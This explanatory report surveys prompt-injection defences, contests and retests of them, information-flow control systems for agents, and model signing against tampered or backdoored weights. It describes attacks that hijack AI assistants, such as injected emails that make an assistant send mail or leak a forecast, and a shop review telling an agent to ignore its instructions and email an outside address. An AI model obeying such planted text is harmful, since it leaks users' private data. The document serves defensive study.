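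All the test documents contained variations on one simple attack, and none was designed to get past Spotlighting. Another defence, which put examples of injections in the prompt, reduced the attack's success rate to below 5%, but the researchers distrusted this result because the examples resembled the attacks in the test. They expected Spotlighting to cope better with new attacks because it addresses the structural problem, though they did not test this.

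They also said they did not clearly understand why Spotlighting works. Shi and colleagues offer an explanation based on their own version, which inserted a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. They found that it worked mainly by breaking up phrases that would otherwise trigger the model to obey, and suspected that it would be less effective in some languages. If they are right, Spotlighting disrupts particular wordings more than it shows the model where a text came from, which would help explain why new wordings get through.

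### Prompt Shields, the detector

Microsoft launched a separate detector, Prompt Shields, in the same month. Prompt Shields extended an earlier jailbreak detector to text from third parties, such as emails and web pages (Zarfati, 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*). Microsoft (2025) says it trained this classifier on known attacks in several languages and continually updates it. When the detector flags a text, the application has to block it or respond in some other way. Microsoft's security software can also show the alert to a company's security staff.

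Prompt Shields now scans users' messages, documents and the results of tool calls, according to Microsoft's documentation. Spotlighting became an optional part of it in 2025 and is off by default. It encodes documents in Base64, which turns every three characters into four and so lengthens a plain English document by about a third. Hines and colleagues recommended this encoding only for the most capable models. When Microsoft announced the preview, it repeated the fall in the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2% but did not mention that the test attacks were fixed in advance.

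### An email assistant open to attack

Microsoft then invited the public to attack its defences. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the company ran with researchers in Germany and Austria. Entrants emailed a simulated assistant and tried to make it send an email without the user's permission. The assistant ran on Phi-3-medium, a small open Microsoft model, or on GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to prioritise some sources of instructions over others.

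An attack had to get through several stages:

1. In two of the four levels, the assistant searched a mailbox, so the attacker's email had to be relevant enough for the search to find it.
2. The email had to get past the defence.
3. The model had to call the email tool.
4. The call had to contain the right recipient and message. In the hardest task, the message had to include a profit forecast from someone else's email.

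The contest used Spotlighting, Prompt Shields, two other detectors called the LLM judge and TaskTracker, and a combination of all four. The LLM judge was a language model instructed to look for injections. TaskTracker compared a model's activations before and after it read the emails to see whether the text had changed the model's task.

Entrants knew which defence they faced and learned which stages each attempt had passed, but they could not see the assistant's reply, its full instructions or the exact markers. Failed attempts carried no penalty, and the organisers paid prizes. The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025. For the second, in March and April 2025, the organisers used the first phase's attacks to strengthen the defences. In total, 839 people made 461,640 submissions.

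### What held in the contest

Fewer than 1% of the roughly 371,000 submissions in the first phase succeeded from start to finish. About 24,000 made the assistant send exactly the email the attacker wanted, but the detectors flagged nearly nine in ten of those. Undetected emails triggered the email tool about 4% of the time, compared with 19% for detected ones, so entrants often had to weaken an attack to hide it.

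The defences differed greatly:

| Defence | Teams that beat it | Average submissions before a team's first success | Attacks caught in a later replay | Real emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60% | 89 | 60% | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | not given | not a detector | not a detector |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% | 4% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 5% |
| All together | 17% | not given | 99.8% | 10% |

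The first column covers teams that tried to steal the profit forecast from the assistant running on GPT-4o-mini. The second column averages over all four levels, and some teams needed far more attempts than others. The replay used 25,323 first-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool. For the last column, the researchers ran the detectors on 1,000 emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. These emails were longer and messier than the ones invented for the contest.

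Prompt Shields was the weakest defence but the only detector that raised no false alarms on the Enron emails. Ordinary work emails contain many instructions, such as requests to send a report, so a classifier given only the text struggles to tell them from attacks. In the second phase, an updated version of Prompt Shields caught 49% of the attacks that triggered the tool, while the judge caught 96.5%.

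Combining the defences reduced the number of successful teams, but about one in six still got through. In the replay, adding the other detectors to the judge cut the share of missed attacks only from 0.6% to 0.2%, and doubled the share of harmless emails wrongly flagged from 5% to 10%. An office that receives 1,000 harmless emails a day would get about 50 more false alarms daily. The researchers considered 10% too high for a live system without further adjustment.

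Nobody beat the full combination of defences on GPT-4o-mini in the second phase. That is encouraging, but the phase was shorter, drew fewer submissions and used only the two simpler email levels. The organisers had also updated the detectors, revised the assistant's instructions and blocked close copies of earlier attacks at the same time, so Abdelnabi and colleagues can't tell which change was responsible.

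With Spotlighting, almost no attacks on Phi-3 succeeded in the levels with many emails, but the researchers suspect that the model could not process the marked text. A model that cannot understand its emails will also fail to follow an attacker's instructions in them, so a low success rate alone does not show that the defence works. The researchers therefore regard the GPT-4o-mini results as more realistic.

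### The attacks as shared test data

Microsoft released all the submissions under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. They include 208,095 different prompts, with a record of which stages each submission passed. The researchers also published the contest software and every defence except the Prompt Shields classifier. They supplied that classifier's verdicts, so others can check the analysis but can't rerun the classifier.

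Replaying the attacks on models that were not in the contest gave much higher success rates than other benchmarks had. In a revised version of their paper, Abdelnabi and colleagues report these rates:

| Model | Success rate of replayed attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47.0% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 32.0% |
| GPT-5, with high reasoning effort | 22.8% |

Meta's SecAlign model had scored below 5% on earlier benchmarks, and GPT-5 had scored at most 0.2% on the agent benchmarks. The contest's attacks often imitated normal office mail, while the older benchmarks reused a few templates. Nobody had adapted the replayed attacks to these models, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

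The data can also help people write new attacks. The researchers had GPT-5.4 sort successful entries into twelve families and write 500 new prompts from them. These succeeded 18% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. The researchers did not try to improve the prompts that failed. The published collection also gives defenders a harder test than they had before.

### Twelve defences, tested again

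In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and other organisations published the joint study that showed how easily adaptive attacks beat twelve recent defences. Nasr and colleagues tested four from the companies in this report: Microsoft's Spotlighting, Meta's SecAlign and Prompt Guard, and Google's Model Armor, a commercial filter. The table shows success rates first for a fixed attack and then for an automated adaptive search, on 80 cases from the AgentDojo benchmark:

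| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% |

The study reports that the success rate of attacks on Spotlighting rose from as low as 1% to above 95% when attackers adapted. The 1% was measured on a model that Meta had already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama, Spotlighting barely reduced the success of even the fixed attack. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time on three of the four models, but only 47% of the time on GPT-5 Mini. The researchers believe a larger search budget would break Spotlighting on that model too, but they did not show it.

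GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack without any added defence, so those attacks could not show whether Spotlighting helped. Under the adaptive search, Spotlighting cut the attackers' success rate from 75% to 47%. Adaptive testing therefore revealed the benefit of a defence as well as exposing weak ones.

The other defences mostly did as badly. Attacks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist jailbreaks, and against StruQ, the predecessor of SecAlign. Chawin Sitawarin, one of the study's lead authors, had co-written the StruQ paper. The filter PIGuard did best, with attacks succeeding 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 49% and 64% of the time on the other three models. But it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

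Model Armor reduced the share of tasks Gemini completed to 59%. Spotlighting had almost no effect on Gemini's share but reduced Llama's from 57% to 39%. Prompt Guard had little effect on any model's share, although the researchers wrote that all the filters substantially harmed performance.

### The people's contest, and the limits of the scores

The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and beat every scenario in the contest. In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison somewhat favours people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search had only one run of up to 800 queries. The best individual who attempted all 29 scored 75%.

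The share of successful submissions in the contest is a poor measure of a defence, because participants varied in skill, spent different amounts of effort on each challenge, and could resubmit variations of an attack that worked. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it, but Spotlighting probably did not make the model that much easier to attack.

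Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the twelve defences by their scores. They mostly tested each one on the benchmark that its inventors had used, so a jailbreak defence and an email defence faced different tasks. The AgentDojo table covers only three of that benchmark's four settings. They deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They argue that a defence is not secure if it can be broken with a day of computing on rented hardware.

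This standard suits a defence that a company advertises as a solution. It is less useful for estimating the risk that remains in a company's own product, where attackers may have little time, little feedback and no knowledge of the defences.

### Retests in 2026

Later tests with different attacks and models produced similar results for defences that depend on the model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract hidden information through direct prompt injection, in campaigns of 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on a model held for 247 to 277 rounds before failing almost completely, so they would have appeared secure in a test that stopped after 200.

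Filtering the output prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks in the same study. This is promising, but filtering is probably easier when the developer knows which secret to block. The email assistant may have to protect any private detail in any message, and some of the messages it sends should contain such details.

*MINE* (2026) presents a new defence for models that answer questions from documents, and tests it against an attack designed with full knowledge of how the defence works. On short documents, the attack succeeded 4.8% of the time and the model answered 85% of questions correctly. On longer documents, the attack succeeded 23% of the time and accuracy was 65%.

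The researchers used the same attack on older methods. Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, let through 16% of attacks on short documents and 40% on long ones. Few attacks succeeded against MELON, one of the twelve defences in the joint study, but the model answered only 9.8% and 0.9% of questions correctly because MELON discarded the documents along with the attacks. These comparisons probably understate the older methods' weaknesses, since the researchers designed the attack to beat their own defence.

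### What a weak layer is worth

Microsoft does not claim that Spotlighting or Prompt Shields can stop every injection. It prefers deterministic controls where possible, but argues that defences which work only some of the time still make attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Some defences make attacks harder than others. In the joint study, the typical successful search on Gemini 2.5 Pro took 13 queries without a defence, 14 with Spotlighting, 21 with Prompt Guard and 22 with Model Armor. A program can easily make 22 queries. The contest's LLM judge did better, since successful teams needed on average nearly six times as many submissions as they did against Prompt Shields. That difference would matter to a person writing emails by hand, but much less to an automated search.

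Real attackers also have disadvantages that these tests remove. Someone who emails a stranger usually doesn't learn whether a detector flagged the message or the assistant ignored it. Each failed attempt may alert the company's security staff, whereas contest entrants could fail hundreds of times without consequence. A detector that misses many attacks can still reveal that an attack is under way, a benefit that success rates don't measure.

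Microsoft therefore adds controls that don't depend on recognising an injection. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that Copilot could leak data through the address of an image, the company blocked that method. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it, which adds a step but stops an attacker from sending mail unseen. Microsoft advises developers to assume that injections will succeed and to design their systems to contain the damage.

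Nasr and colleagues left one family of defences out of their tests because their attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios. An agent with this kind of defence plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so an injected instruction cannot add a step to the plan. The researchers note that such agents can do fewer kinds of task, because many tasks require reading something before deciding what to do next.

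## Tracking where data came from: Google's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES and SPIDES

In the agents that Nasr and colleagues left out of their tests, ordinary software around the model records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, then blocks any action that those records forbid. This defence doesn't depend on a model to recognise an attack. It is called information-flow control, and computer scientists developed it in the 1970s for conventional programs. Google applied it to agents in CaMeL (2025), and Microsoft in FIDES (2025) and SPIDES (2026).

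### One model plans and another reads

All three systems build on the dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, passes results between them.

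Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the address that a customer gave in an email:

1. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the address in the email.
2. The orchestrator stores the answer under a name such as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model calls the email tool with `$VAR1` as the recipient.
4. The orchestrator fills in the real address and sends the message.

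If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's private mail, the quarantined model may follow it but cannot forward anything. The privileged model, which can forward mail, never receives the instruction. An attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, in which case every step of the plan runs as intended but the report goes to the attacker.

### CaMeL: a plan written as a program

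CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, comes from researchers at Google and ETH Zürich and deals with the wrong address as well as the forwarded mail. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension, explains the original design. The privileged model writes the whole plan in advance, as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the report, it might look like this:

```
email = read_latest_email(sender="customer")
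address = quarantined_model("Find the address", email)
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each call, it runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026), a position paper mostly from NVIDIA, gives a simplified example in which the agent may create a calendar event only if every invitee is trusted.

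In the report example, the policy could block sending the file to anyone not on the file's list of readers, including an address the attacker had planted. But the interpreter cannot distinguish a planted address from a real one. If the customer isn't on the list either, the policy also blocks the real address, and CaMeL has to ask the user.

CaMeL does not protect the content of text, so a poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary. Its designers left this problem out of scope. A program can also leak information without breaking any policy. If it fetches a public web page only when a private record contains "yes", the page's owner learns the answer from the visit, even though the record was never sent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks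 of this general type, one through errors that the attacker triggers.

### FIDES: how labels combine

CaMeL's planner has to write its program before it has seen any results. FIDES lets the planner choose its next step after each result, as most agents do. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. The integrity label $I$ is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label $R$ is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

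$$(I_1,R_1)\sqcup(I_2,R_2)=(I_1\sqcup I_2,\;R_1\cap R_2)$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ means "take the stricter of the two", so the result is untrusted if either part is. The symbol $\cap$ means "keep only the people who appear in both sets".

For example, suppose an assistant summarises three emails for a user and tries to send the summary to the user's manager. The manager received two of the emails, but the third was between the user and the personnel department. Only the user is a permitted reader of all three. A strict policy would therefore block the summary even if it doesn't mention the third email, because its label depends on all the data that went into it.

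FIDES checks two main rules before a tool call:

- An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if untrusted data did not influence it.
- Data may go out only if everyone who will receive it is a permitted reader.

The agent's conversation also has a label, which combines the labels of everything the planner has read. Reading a single untrusted email would make the conversation untrusted and block every later payment. To prevent this, FIDES stores data in a variable, hidden from the planner, whenever showing it would make the conversation's label stricter. The planner can still read the trusted parts of a result and pass the hidden parts to a tool by variable name. A policy can therefore require the recipient of a message to be trusted while allowing the message's text to come from the web.

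Some tasks need the planner to learn something from the hidden text. Costa and colleagues use the example of a user who wants the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar:

1. The planner fetches the emails, and FIDES hides their contents.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request. The software forces the answer to be "yes" or "no".
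3. The planner reads that one word.
4. If it is "yes", the planner has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another hidden variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool.

An attacker can make a yes-or-no answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it, such as an order to transfer money. FIDES therefore records the type of each value along with its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would refuse untrusted free text. The attacker can still put false details into the calendar.

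### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested CaMeL and FIDES mainly on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Meta used for LlamaFirewall and SecAlign. Its 97 tasks take place in a simulated office workspace, travel service, bank and Slack chat. The version that Costa and colleagues used has 36 attack goals. Each test pairs a task with an attack goal from the same setting and plants the attacker's text in data that the agent will read. Programs then check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

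According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for the same model without a defence, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as the undefended model. Two of its designers, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr, also helped create AgentDojo, so they knew the test well when they designed the defence.

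FIDES lost more. Costa and colleagues compared it with a basic agent, both running on GPT-4o. The shares of completed tasks come from runs without attacks:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

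The paper's summary says that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner, meaning 8 percentage points more than the basic agent *with the same policies* (second row). FIDES averages about 50% over the four settings, compared with about 84% for the unprotected agent (first row). Better models narrow this gap. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES beat the basic agent with policies by 16 points because o1 was better at using the variables.

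Some failures are intentional. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which information-flow policies are designed to prevent. Costa and colleagues' breakdown of the tasks implies that in about 20 of the 97, the agent needs to see some data before it can choose its next step. Sixteen of those are banking or Slack tasks.

The zero in the table comes from a test in which the labels were right by construction, because Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. The test shows that the enforcement works when the labels are correct, but it does not measure how often people would label real data correctly. The zero also leaves out three attacks, all in Slack, that AgentDojo's own program counted as successful against FIDES with policies. The researchers excluded these after checking them by hand, because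 they did not consider cases such as a Slack message with no link and no confidential information to be real injections. The user might still object to a message that an attacker wrote.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Xiang and colleagues argue that AgentDojo makes fixed plans look better than they are, since by one count only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan or policy. In real work, even missing software or an outdated interface can break a plan written in advance. They want agents to be able to revise their plans, though they accept that this gives untrusted data a way to influence them. They propose letting a model judge each revision while it sees only short, structured information, never the raw text of an email or web page. This again relies on a model that can be wrong, but an attacker would have much less room to manipulate it.

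AgentDojo is also a static test, so Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a similar defence that checks each tool call against a list of rules. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks, because Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that sells agent security, used one small model and one handwritten attack, and concede that disguising the malicious instruction may have made the agent less likely to follow it. They did not test CaMeL or FIDES.

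A mathematical proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as its assumptions hold. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used proof-checking software to analyse small model agents. He proved that an agent with a fixed plan leaks nothing extra if, by the time it first reads untrusted content, a monitor has permanently withdrawn every tool that an injection could use. The proof assumes that each injected instruction triggers a single tool call, and it doesn't cover attacks that do damage without leaking data. Dongol notes that a monitor that denied every call would pass his test, so developers have to measure separately how many tasks an agent can still complete.

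Other researchers have extended CaMeL to several agents working together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), one agent queries a database and another coordinates the work. Both receive the planted text as tool output, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted and keeps it from changing either agent's plan.

### SPIDES: a shop page with a hostile review

FIDES works best when each tool does one thing and returns data that software can label, such as an email with a sender and a list of recipients. A browser agent, which operates websites in the user's accounts, meets neither condition. A click can follow a link or delete an account, and one web page can contain a shop's own text, a stranger's review and the user's saved card, all from the same address.

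Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, a paper from Microsoft and two European research institutes, have the website's operator supply the labels. Their example is a shop page selling earphones called Aurora Buds for £79. The latest review tells the agent to ignore its instructions and email an outside address. The page also shows the last four digits of the user's saved card. SPIDES would handle it like this:

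1. The shop's operator marks the product name and price as trusted and the review as untrusted. It also marks the card details as readable only by the user and shop.com.
2. SPIDES gives the agent a text version of the page. The agent reads the name and price, but sees `[var_2]` in place of the review and `[var_3]` in place of the card details.
3. If the agent needs the card details, it asks SPIDES to reveal `[var_3]`. The conversation's permitted readers shrink from everyone to the user and shop.com. The review stays hidden.
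4. If the agent also reveals the review, the conversation becomes untrusted. From then on, the agent may send data only to shop.com unless the user approves. It also needs approval to click anything on a site where the user may have an account, including the shop's own "buy" button.

The list of readers limits where the data may go only after untrusted content has entered the conversation. At step 3, everything the agent has read is still trusted, so SPIDES would let it type the card details into another site, on the reasoning that no attacker could have influenced the decision. A mistake by the planner could therefore still reveal the details.

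Both rules depend on the type of action. SPIDES always lets the agent look at a page. Typing into a form without submitting it, or clicking on a site outside the user's trusted list, can send data, so SPIDES allows these actions if either the conversation and the data are trusted or the site is a permitted reader. Clicking or submitting on a trusted site could use the user's account, so SPIDES requires both the conversation and the data to be trusted. SPIDES blocks tools that run arbitrary code, because it can't predict what they will do.

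### Twenty-eight websites and five models

Existing benchmarks had no suitable labels, so Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed network of 28 websites that includes a shop, a social network and a search engine. They wrote 56 attacks and 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites. Attackers plant text on their own websites, in posts on trusted sites, or in advertisements.

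Fifty of the attacks inject instructions. Whenever the attacker's instruction reached the agent's main model, the test software replaced the model's next actions with the attacker's, so a well-trained model got no credit for ignoring the instruction. The other six attacks plant false data, such as a fact the user's task depends on, and for these the models ran normally.

Zverev and colleagues compared SPIDES with two other defences. SOPGuard requires approval when the agent moves data from one site to another, extending the rule by which browsers keep sites apart. UCM hides untrusted content, but lets the main model read short answers about it, such as a number or a choice from a list. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of tasks completed, averaged over five runs:

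| Model | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, SOPGuard | Attacks, SPIDES | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 58% | 0% | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95% | 58% | 0% | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 73% | 0% | 89% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72% | 66% | 0% | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57% | 53% | 0% | 58% | 67% |

Across the five models, attacks succeeded 53.2% to 73.2% of the time against SOPGuard and 4.6% to 6.8% of the time against UCM. All of UCM's failures came from the planted data. A short answer from the quarantined model has no room for an instruction, but it can still be false, and UCM does not record that the answer came from an untrusted source. When Zverev and colleagues changed UCM to keep those answers hidden, the changed version also stopped every attack but completed fewer tasks than SPIDES.

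SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the tasks. On Claude Opus 5.5 it did better than the unprotected agent because the provider's safety filter sometimes refused to process files containing passwords, and SPIDES happened to hide those files from the main model. The more typical result was a drop of 5 to 11 percentage points, on the two GPT models and Claude Sonnet 5. Zverev and colleagues estimate that a task costs $0.37 to $1.42 with SPIDES and $0.17 to $0.66 without it.

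Two tests show why the boundary between websites is the wrong place to check. In one attack, a private message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. The data never leaves the site, so SOPGuard allowed the copying in all 25 runs. SPIDES let the agent type the address into the profile but stopped it from saving the change. An ordinary task required the agent to compare a discount on a deals site with the price on a shopping search engine. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs because the product's name had to cross between sites, while SPIDES asked in four.

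### Labels, site operators and approvals

The 0% in the table depends on correct labels. The researchers labelled MicroNet themselves and put 16 of its 28 sites on the user's trusted list, including every site where the user had an account. On the real web, the user would have to maintain that list, and the operators of the listed sites would have to mark up their pages.

Almost no ordinary site could have those marks yet, and SPIDES works badly without them. It treats anything unmarked on a trusted site as trusted and public. If a user added a shop with unmarked pages to the list of trusted sites, the hostile review would reach the agent as trusted text. If the user left the shop off the list, SPIDES would hide the review but treat the user as having no account there. It would then treat the card details as public and would not guard the "buy" button as an action on the user's account.

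SPIDES therefore needs a shared web convention. Its labels are two new HTML attributes, one for integrity and one for permitted readers, and they protect users only if many sites apply them in the same way and agents from different companies obey them. Neither site operators nor agent developers have much reason to adopt the labels before the other group does. Zverev and colleagues compare adding the labels to adding descriptions for screen readers, which many sites already do, and expect the work to be manageable for most operators. But a missing label can do more harm than a missing description, because it can expose a card number.

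Even perfect labels would leave some gaps, because SPIDES lists permitted readers by website and can't distinguish two people who use the same one. If the user's doctor and a stranger both have accounts on one social network, SPIDES can't permit a message to the doctor but block it to the stranger. Labels can also be wrong, since a site's operator can mislabel its own advertisements as trusted and a criminal who breaks into a site can change its labels.

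The remaining decisions fall to the user. SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. At SPIDES's rate, someone who ran 20 tasks a day would see about 37 requests, nearly all of them harmless. Zverev and colleagues assumed an ideal user who approves every legitimate request and refuses every malicious one. Real users get tired, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

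Security also depends on exactly what the user approves. Dongol analyses an agent that shows a user a draft reply and may use the email tool once after she approves it. A hijacked agent can use that permission to send her private data instead, and the monitor then blocks the reply she wanted. If her approval covers only that exact message, the agent can send nothing else. Even then, an attacker who can measure the timing of messages may learn whether the private data matched her reply.

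### Patterns from several companies, and use in products

Developers can avoid many of these decisions by building an agent that does less. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work at organisations including IBM, Google, the telecoms company Swisscom and ETH Zürich. One is Beat Buesser, who led IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety with current language models. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to build such agents:

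| Pattern | Example | What the design prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | A support chatbot picks from a fixed list of replies and links | Results never return to the model, so they cannot redirect it |
| Plan, then execute | An assistant plans to read a calendar and email it to the boss | A calendar entry can change the email's text but not its recipient |
| Map-reduce | A separate model checks each file and answers whether it is an invoice | A malicious file can only get itself counted as an invoice |
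| Dual model | A quarantined model extracts an address for the privileged model | The model with tools never reads the untrusted text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Untrusted text cannot add steps to the program |
| Context minimisation | A car dealer's chatbot turns a request into a database search, then deletes the request | A customer's order to give a discount is gone before the chatbot answers |

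The paper applies the patterns to ten applications, including a medical chatbot, a tool for screening job applicants and a programming agent. The patterns are design advice, not a specification, and the paper does not measure attack success rates. Developers can still use them today without waiting for websites to add labels, because developers decide what their agents are allowed to do.

There is little evidence that companies run full information-flow control in their products. Zverev and colleagues write that most prompt-injection defences in use, such as filters and trained models, are probabilistic, meaning that they work only some of the time. Installation is one obstacle. Narisetty and colleagues note that a company would have to rewrite its agent to use CaMeL or adopt a new planner to use FIDES, whereas Progent can sit between an existing agent and its tools. Microsoft has published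 code for FIDES and SPIDES. Narisetty and colleagues refer to a deployed form of FIDES but do not name a product, and they warn that it treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

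## Poisoned and altered models: Microsoft's backdoor scanner and the model-signing specification

Information-flow control limits what a hijacked agent can do, but a company that downloads its model from the internet also needs to know whether the model itself is sound. Someone may have altered the files after the maker released them. Or the maker, or someone who tampered with the training data, may have planted a backdoor before release. Google, NVIDIA and other companies have written a specification for signing models so that users can detect altered files. In February 2026, Microsoft published a method of scanning models for backdoors.

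Reading a model's files helps with neither problem, since a model is mostly billions of numbers. Google calls the weights "uninspectable" and gives this as a reason for signing them.

### One altered file

The signing specification belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* how one signature covers all of a model's files. The specification relies on hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and any change to the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash under SHA-256, a common hashing method.

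Suppose a company publishes a model as three weights files and two smaller files, and an attacker alters one of them:

1. The company's signing program computes a hash of each file.
2. It lists every file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the company's private key and saves the result as a separate signature file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. The attacker breaks into a site that hosts a copy of the model and changes some numbers in the second weights file.
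5. A user downloads the model and the signature file. Her verification program uses the company's public certificate to check that the company signed this manifest. The check passes, because the attacker left the manifest alone.
6. The program computes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. Four match and the second weights file does not, so the program reports an error.

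The attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but the company's signature would then no longer match it. He could sign the new manifest with his own key, but the user has told her program whose signature to expect. This protection fails if she specified the wrong publisher, for example because she found the model under an account with a name similar to the company's.

Companies can sign models with the keys and certificates they already use for other software. They can also use Sigstore, a free signing service, which issues a short-lived certificate tied to an account and records the signing in a public log.

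### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, and that NGC was the first major model hub to offer signing. NVIDIA's security guide for its business software reports only that the company has "started signing" models in the catalogue and eventually wants to cover all of them. The guide may be older, or it may also count models from other publishers.

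IBM signs its Granite models but labels the feature experimental. Google tried signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle signed each model with the uploader's account during upload, then checked the signature and displayed the result.

Few users probably verify signatures, given the work involved, though nobody appears to have published a count. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's software automatically checks its downloads for errors, but users must check the signature themselves. They have to find out which version of the model the software uses, download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run a command. The certificate comes from the same NVIDIA service as the model, so a user who fetches everything at once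 might not notice if an attacker had taken over that service and replaced all three. Kaggle's design saves users this work, but they have to trust Kaggle's result unless they repeat the check.

### The copies that people run

Many people who run a model on their own computer never use the files its maker signed. They use a quantised copy, usually made by a third party, which stores each weight in fewer bits (often about four instead of sixteen) so that the model fits in less memory. Quantisation changes the weights files, so the maker's signature does not apply to the copy. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who planted a backdoor while quantising the model could sign the result just as validly.

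A user could check the copy by quantising the original and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai studied whether this is possible for the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, a common format for quantised models. Two contained no usable file. None of the other 198 recorded the build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings), which can affect rounding and therefore the hash. So nobody could verify any of the 198 by their strict standard, which requires a record of every input.

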